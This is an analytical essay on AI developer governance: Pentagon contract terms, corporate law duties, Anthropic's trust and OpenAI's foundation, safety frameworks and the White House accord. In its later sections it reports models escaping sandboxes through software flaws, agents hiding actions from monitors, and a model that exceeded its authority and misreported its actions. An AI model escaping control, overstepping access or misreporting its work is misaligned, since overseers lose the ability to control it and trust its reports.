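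There is also little law on autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own policy, and Congress has not banned autonomous weapons.

An "all lawful uses" term therefore offers less protection than it seems to. Congress should fix the law, since Anthropic is unelected, but that may take years, and a supplier has to decide what to sell in the meantime.

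### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The contract language OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit would loosen if the department relaxed its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, according to press reports.

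OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees, but he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it might have more practical power to block a military request than Anthropic did, because its software would be running while the department used the model. The Pentagon's preference for OpenAI therefore probably had more to do with OpenAI accepting the principle of lawful use, which Anthropic didn't, than with the fear of losing a model in mid-operation.

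The speed of the switch shows how little one developer's limits can protect the public. Those limits restrict the Pentagon only if every developer with a good enough model insists on similar ones, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that less likely. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that section 4713 could now reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This may be overstated, since the department still needs a reasonable security concern. But a classifier that blocks requests for cyberattacks could also hinder the military, and most leading developers have similar safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade groups, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

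Congress could amend section 4713 so that a limit stated openly in a contract does not count as manipulation. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company with limits it disliked. Congress could also write its own rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

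## Can a company's structure put safety ahead of profit?

Anthropic put a lot of business at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Its managers could do that because nobody with power over them stopped them. Whether the company would do the same under other managers, or with much more money at stake, depends partly on who has the power to replace its managers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built unusual structures to keep that power away from ordinary investors.

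### What directors owe shareholders

Most large American companies, including Meta and Alphabet, are Delaware corporations. Their directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders (the duty of loyalty). Neither duty requires them to take every profitable opportunity. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess informed directors who had no conflict of interest and honestly believed their decision would help the company.

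This leaves an ordinary board a lot of freedom to delay a dangerous model. Suppose the board of Alder, the largest of the invented developers, delays a launch by two months at a cost of $1 billion. If the directors think a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, they are protecting shareholders, and a shareholder who sued them would almost certainly lose.

The directors have less freedom when all the harm would fall on other people. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the site's public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge objected that they had openly rejected making money for shareholders as a goal. In 2024 the same court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to the wider economy, where most of its shareholders also have investments. An Alder director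 who admitted that a delay was right for humanity but would only ever cost shareholders money would therefore risk a lawsuit, so a well-advised director would give a different reason for it.

### The duty to watch for disaster

Delaware directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders can win by proving that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings, but both are very hard to prove.

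Two shareholder suits over safety got further than most. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. Ice cream was the company's whole business, but its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead in 2019. In 2021, another Delaware court allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

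Model safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream company, so a board that received no reports on it would risk liability. But a company can meet most of its duty to monitor safety by setting up a committee, as OpenAI has done and as the companies in September's White House accord promised to do. To win a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, a shareholder would probably have to show that OpenAI's directors personally knew about the warning signs one of its teams had seen.

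*Caremark* also works better against illegal conduct than against lawful risks. In 2009 a Delaware court rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to risky mortgages, because judging business risks is part of running a bank. California's SB 53 may therefore influence directors more than its small fines suggest, since a director who knowingly lets managers ignore the company's safety framework is now letting the company break the law. Even then, shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages would normally go to the company rather than to the people its model injured.

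### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The honest director who got into trouble at Alder would be protected at a PBC.

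A director who cared mostly about profit would probably be protected from liability too. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. A court must accept the board's balance if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Anthropic's explanation of its trust accurately describes PBC status as giving the board "legal latitude", but that status doesn't require directors to be careful about safety.

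Only shareholders can enforce the balance. The statute expressly excludes any duty of directors to the people the company affects, so someone harmed by a model can't sue the board for ignoring them. To sue over the balance, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less.

That exception makes a big difference at Anthropic's size. Its offering price of $83 a share valued the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is $22 billion. Since the listing on 19 November 2026, a shareholder has been able to meet the threshold with about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A charity that thought Anthropic was taking too many risks could buy that many, and so could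 a hedge fund that thought it was too cautious, though neither would be likely to win.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can also give up that status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only board approval and a majority of shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a PBC. By May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of abandoning its public mission, xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status.

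### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and investors could not vote on who sat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

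Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this "double trouble", in which people appointed to protect a mission harm both investors and the mission. The attempt nearly destroyed the company, and OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start potential competitors.

The episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop an unsafe release, though, because there was no particular release to stop. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Fried and Reiter think the safety mission was probably at least part of the reason. Either way, the directors explained themselves so badly that employees had little reason to side with them. They might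 have found more support if they had pointed to a specific danger. But any future board has to consider that employees and a major investor may be able to take the business elsewhere.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors got the rest. The foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors.

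The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to block the deal, because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for several conditions:

- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission. They have to ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
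- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, though the chair can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not also directors of OpenAI Group.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

The rule on safety decisions goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. An OpenAI director who approved a dangerous launch could not defend the decision by saying shareholders needed the revenue. The committee's veto is also unusually direct, since most boards would have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive to stop a product.

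The overlap between the two boards is the obvious weakness. When the deal closed, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If that board approved an unsafe launch, the foundation's directors would mostly be reviewing their own decision. They could also replace committee members who kept saying no. Requiring two foundation directors to stay off the Group's board helps with access to information, but those two can't outvote the rest.

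OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, but managers may have decided this without pressure from the committee. A veto can be shown to work only when the committee refuses a launch that managers want, and no such case has become public.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken an understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit serving the public, and had enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to stay purely nonprofit and that developing advanced AI took more money than donors would give. Its lawyers pointed out that Musk had discussed making it a for-profit company and had proposed merging it with Tesla, according to Banker's *OpenAI спечели делото срещу Илон Мъск* (2026).

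The case went to a three-week trial in Oakland, California, that ended in May 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, including the claims against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

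The judgment left OpenAI's structure in place without deciding whether the company had betrayed its original purpose. Musk called the result a technicality, which is fair, though time limits exist partly because undoing a company's structure becomes more disruptive as more people invest in it. Outsiders can expect little from suits like this, since even a co-founder with nearly unlimited money for lawyers couldn't get a ruling on the mission. The two attorneys general are much more likely than any donor to enforce the mission, but they have many other duties.

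### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gives some power over its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in office in late October, with one seat vacant: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

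The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If Dario Amodei insisted on an unsafe release, the trust would have to persuade its four directors to stop him, or replace them with people who would.

Seven of Anthropic's founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

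The trust's powers depend on how easily shareholders can take them away. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), whose authors include lawyers who worked on the design, describes the original arrangement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" for investors and note that Anthropic had not published the full details.

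The share structure adopted for the listing gives insiders a larger role. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees get special voting shares for certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. That might favor voters who care about the mission. But they would be voting on a dispute between outside trustees and the founders who hired them, and OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023.

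The trust therefore seems to protect Anthropic better from impatient investors than from its own founders, which is reassuring only if the founders are more cautious than the investors.

thezvi also argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, without much expertise in AI safety. That criticism is mostly right about the current trustees' careers, although the trust's job is to choose directors, and it doesn't have to evaluate models. The directors need the expertise more. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A drug company executive knows a good deal about products that can kill people. But both would have to rely on Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

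### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds about 60% of its votes, Webull reports. He can stop any release, but no combination of other shareholders can replace him if he wants one to go ahead. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

Meta's record on child safety shows how founder control can delay action on safety. Shareholder activists raised the issue for years at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A board that answered to other shareholders might have acted earlier, since protecting children seems to have been in shareholders' long-term interests.

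xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive and has most of the power. Founder control isn't always worse for safety. A founder who is worried about a model can delay it without fear of losing their job, which the head of an ordinary listed company can't. But everything depends on one person's judgement, and that person can change their mind.

DeepMind tried and failed to avoid depending on its owner. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's founders negotiated for an ethics board, but Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders later spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, who leads the combined Google DeepMind, can recommend against a release, but Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company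 Alphabet, can overrule or replace him. Alphabet's board can replace Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

Suppose each company has a model that would be very profitable but that its safety staff consider too dangerous to release.

| Company | Who could stop the release | Who could then remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, OpenAI Group's board or the foundation's safety committee | OpenAI Group's board could dismiss Altman. The foundation's board could replace that board or the committee's members |
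| Anthropic | Amodei or a majority of the board | The board could dismiss Amodei. The trust could replace four directors, and the founders the other three |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody could keep him out against his own votes |
| xAI | Musk | Probably nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, if Pichai agrees, or Pichai alone | Pichai could replace Hassabis, and Alphabet's board could replace Pichai |

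OpenAI and Anthropic have more people who could say no, and ordinary investors can't easily remove any of them. The middle column lists no safety staff at any company. An internal policy may give safety staff authority, but managers above them can usually change the policy or replace the staff.

### Too little or too much

Critics of these structures usually predict that the guardians, such as Anthropic's trustees and the foundation's directors, will do too little. A developer needs investors' money, its partners' computers and its employees' goodwill, and all three groups gain when it grows. No group with comparable leverage backs the guardians, and nobody can easily measure whether they have served humanity well.

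Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen but add that guardians might do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors. In July 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling their ice cream in Israel. Investors and several US states retaliated against Unilever, which lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted.

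This is a useful warning, but it is only weakly relevant to a dangerous model. Whether to sell ice cream in one country was a political question on which the public disagreed, and no one would die if the board lost the argument. Fried and Reiter draw on only two failures, OpenAI's and Ben & Jerry's, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 20 years before it broke down. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) Their stronger argument is that if one developer's guardians refuse a profitable release, a developer without guardians may release a similar model, and the public gains little. Guardians can still be useful, because a leading developer that waits three months delays the most dangerous capability by up to three months.

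Anthropic's behaviour gives the optimistic view some support. The company turned down the Pentagon and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and both decisions lost it business. But Anthropic's leaders wanted to do both, so the decisions are evidence that the structure can protect cautious managers from investors. Nobody has yet shown that trustees or a foundation can impose caution on managers who don't want it. When a board did remove a frontier developer's chief executive, the only time this has happened, the removal was reversed within a week.

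A law could help by giving guardians something more reliable than their own judgement. For example, it could give the foundation's committee and Anthropic's trustees the right to hire their own evaluators and warn the government. Managers would then find it harder to dismiss their objections as ignorance.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest listing ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised the same day to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said it would not bend to business or political pressure.

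Public shareholders can't vote him out. Together they have at most 49.9% of the general vote and no vote on the trust's four directors. Anthropic also warned them in its filing that it might make decisions that hurt the share price, so a shareholder who later complains that the company delayed a product for safety will have a weak case.

The pressure is more likely to be financial. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That is about $17 billion a quarter, roughly equal to its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A long pause in sales would quickly and seriously hurt most companies in that position.

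But the listing also makes a pause easier to afford. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion from the offering. Even with no revenue, this would cover the coming year's commitments about three times over, though those commitments don't include wages and other costs. Later bills will be larger, so this protection won't last unless Anthropic keeps growing. Anthropic also has a strong reason to use the computers it has already ordered.

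The founders' wealth matters less than it would at most companies because each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but it still matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including certain options. These are worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so he would keep about $4 billion after the pledge. Many employees will also see the value of their savings change every day, and most have not committed to disregarding those changes.

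As a public company, Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports and describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them in a way that matters to the share price. This is a clear advantage for outsiders, because these rules could expose a gap between what managers know about safety and what they tell investors. But the rules protect investors, and a company can comply with them fully while announcing that it is about to do something dangerous.

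OpenAI would find it harder to reassure investors before its own listing, because its shareholders have no kill switch to use against the foundation. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the structure who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the two attorneys general to loosen the October 2025 agreement to get a better price for its shares. The attorneys general would be under pressure to agree, since a successful listing would make the foundation's stake worth more. The first condition to defend would be the one that keeps shareholders' interests out of safety decisions, because new investors would have the most reason to dislike it.

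## Do voluntary safety commitments bind developers?

A company's structure determines who can refuse to release a model, and its safety framework is supposed to set out when they should. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote frameworks before any law required one, and both have since loosened parts of them.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

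GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. In early August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that level for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then required its strictest security for any work involving the model, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

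OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections and limited access to its most powerful hacking features. The company admitted that these limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The framework seems to have made a difference, because OpenAI gave up some useful business to follow it.

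OpenAI decided that its own safeguards were good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), ailabwatch complained that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" is almost meaningless, since sufficient safeguards would be enough for any capability, however dangerous. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk.

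A framework also needs staff to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which included classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards they would need.

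### The pledge Anthropic dropped

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons:

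- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- Governments had done less than it hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

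Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models in February met the conditions for review.

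Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by a supporter at Anthropic, replies that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

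The defence is right about the wording, but a promise to pause is mainly useful when competition makes pausing difficult. The argument from ambiguity is similarly weak, because Anthropic says it had been applying the stricter safeguards when it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have kept doing so. Anthropic's best argument is that some standards may be impossible to meet. If no company can protect its model weights from the strongest states, a strict pledge would have stopped Anthropic while its rivals carried on.

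The two companies' exceptions could also undermine each other. Suppose the companies are equally advanced and each has a model it cannot make safe. Anthropic has no significant lead, so the old pledge no longer restricts it. If it releases its model, OpenAI can consider releasing its own. The public could end up with two dangerous models without either company breaking its commitment about competition.

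### The pauses of August and September

| Decision | What prompted it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI delays its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses higher-risk training environments, announced 31 August | Probably its own models' break-ins during tests | Planned for several weeks; full resumption unclear |
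| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models in September | A research model reached the internet | Ended on 1 October after 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed 28 September | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Still held back on 18 November |

The Preparedness Framework explains only part of what OpenAI did in August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it suspected that Astra had reached Critical. It also admitted that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Accidents seem to have had at least as much effect on the rules as the rules had on the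 company's behaviour.

Outside pressure was also strong, with the AI Kill Switch Act already before Congress, but it doesn't easily explain the details of what OpenAI did. The company began running monitors over all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a pause without taking on the continuing expense of monitoring.

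OpenAI had a clearer reason for the September pause, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training while it strengthened its defences, then had teams of agents try to escape their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in the widely used compression tool Brotli, that let them get out and reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

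OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's fairly modest assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published the results of an earlier pilot review, which had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

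OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the one that commercial interest explains best. Businesses don't want an agent that enters systems without permission and then misreports what it did, so a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also have held it back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it still had a strong product to sell. This doesn't mean its safety reasons were false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and describes a new safety review before each stage from training to release. But because safety and commercial interest both gave OpenAI reason to hold the model back, the decision can't show which mattered more.

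Anthropic paused some work six months after removing its commitment to pause, so the old pledge can't have been the reason. This counts against the view that written pledges are what matter. Managers who are worried enough will stop without a rule. Neither company has yet faced the harder case, a pause that lasts for months while a competitor takes its customers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

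1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and try to ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both groups and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

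The Hugging Face case shows how the layers should work together. The first layer would have monitored the ExploitGym tests, which OpenAI did not monitor in July. The second should have detected the lack of monitoring. If the internal team missed it, an auditor might have caught it, and the board committee could have insisted on a correction.

The accord leaves out most of what would make these promises testable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. It also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law later might make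 sense.

Implementation has been slow, but it has begun. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

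| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. This order could be useful if the auditors help write demanding standards, but it could also let each company choose an auditor and then set a standard it knows it can pass. No deadline has arrived yet, so it is too early to say whether the accord has succeeded or failed.

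### How a promise acquires legal force

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if someone pays for it, if someone invests or buys a product because of it, or if a statute requires the company to keep it.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | The public usually has no contract |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Vague promises rarely count |
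| Deceptive-practices law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | The promise must matter to customers |
| Framework statute | Usually a state attorney general | The company largely writes the framework |

Contract is the simplest way to make a voluntary commitment binding. If a bank pays Anthropic for Claude and the contract requires Anthropic to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, the bank can sue if Anthropic doesn't. Someone who only read the policy online normally can't sue, because they gave nothing in return for it. The bank could recover only its own losses, which might be small if the policy was meant to prevent a biological attack on strangers. But a few large customers could change a developer's behaviour by insisting on notice before it weakens a safeguard.

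Securities law also covers what a company tells investors about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. If Anthropic's registration statement contained a materially false claim about its testing, investors who bought in the November offering could sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For most later statements, they would have to prove intent or recklessness. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is probably too vague for either kind of suit, but a claim that the company ran a particular test before release is specific enough to be proved false.

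The FTC can act when a company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. It has often used this power in privacy cases. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it has to obtain an order and then show that the company violated it.

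A developer can also avoid a deception case by changing its promise before breaking it. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly, so a customer who signed up in March could hardly claim that the old pledge had misled them. The White House accord might be easier to use in such a case. If a company told customers in January that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had not hired one, the FTC could base a case on that specific false statement.

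On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. An inquiry is not an accusation, and the FTC also enforces laws against unfair practices and anticompetitive conduct, so this one may end without a case about broken safety promises.

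California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law, so enforcement does not depend on finding a misled customer or investor. The companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

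This split makes sense because a legal document needs stable wording, while an internal policy has to change as researchers learn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also substantive, with sections on loss of control, incident response and security. But the split may mean that the law doesn't cover the most ambitious promises. In February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and the dispute was over a sentence in the Preparedness Framework. In a similar dispute today, OpenAI could reply that the law doesn't cover that document. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to follow every public commitment on catastrophic risk until they give notice of a change, though some companies would then publish fewer commitments.

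### Slowing down together

Suppose Alder and an equally strong rival each have a new model that would be safer after six more months of work. The table shows Alder's expected profit after subtracting its share of the cost of a possible disaster. The rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Alder releases | $7 billion | $4 billion |

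Alder earns more by releasing than by waiting, whether or not its rival releases, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore release and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had waited. These figures are invented, and the result changes if customers would leave a company whose agents misbehave. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been such a case. The problem is worst for risks that fall mostly on other people.

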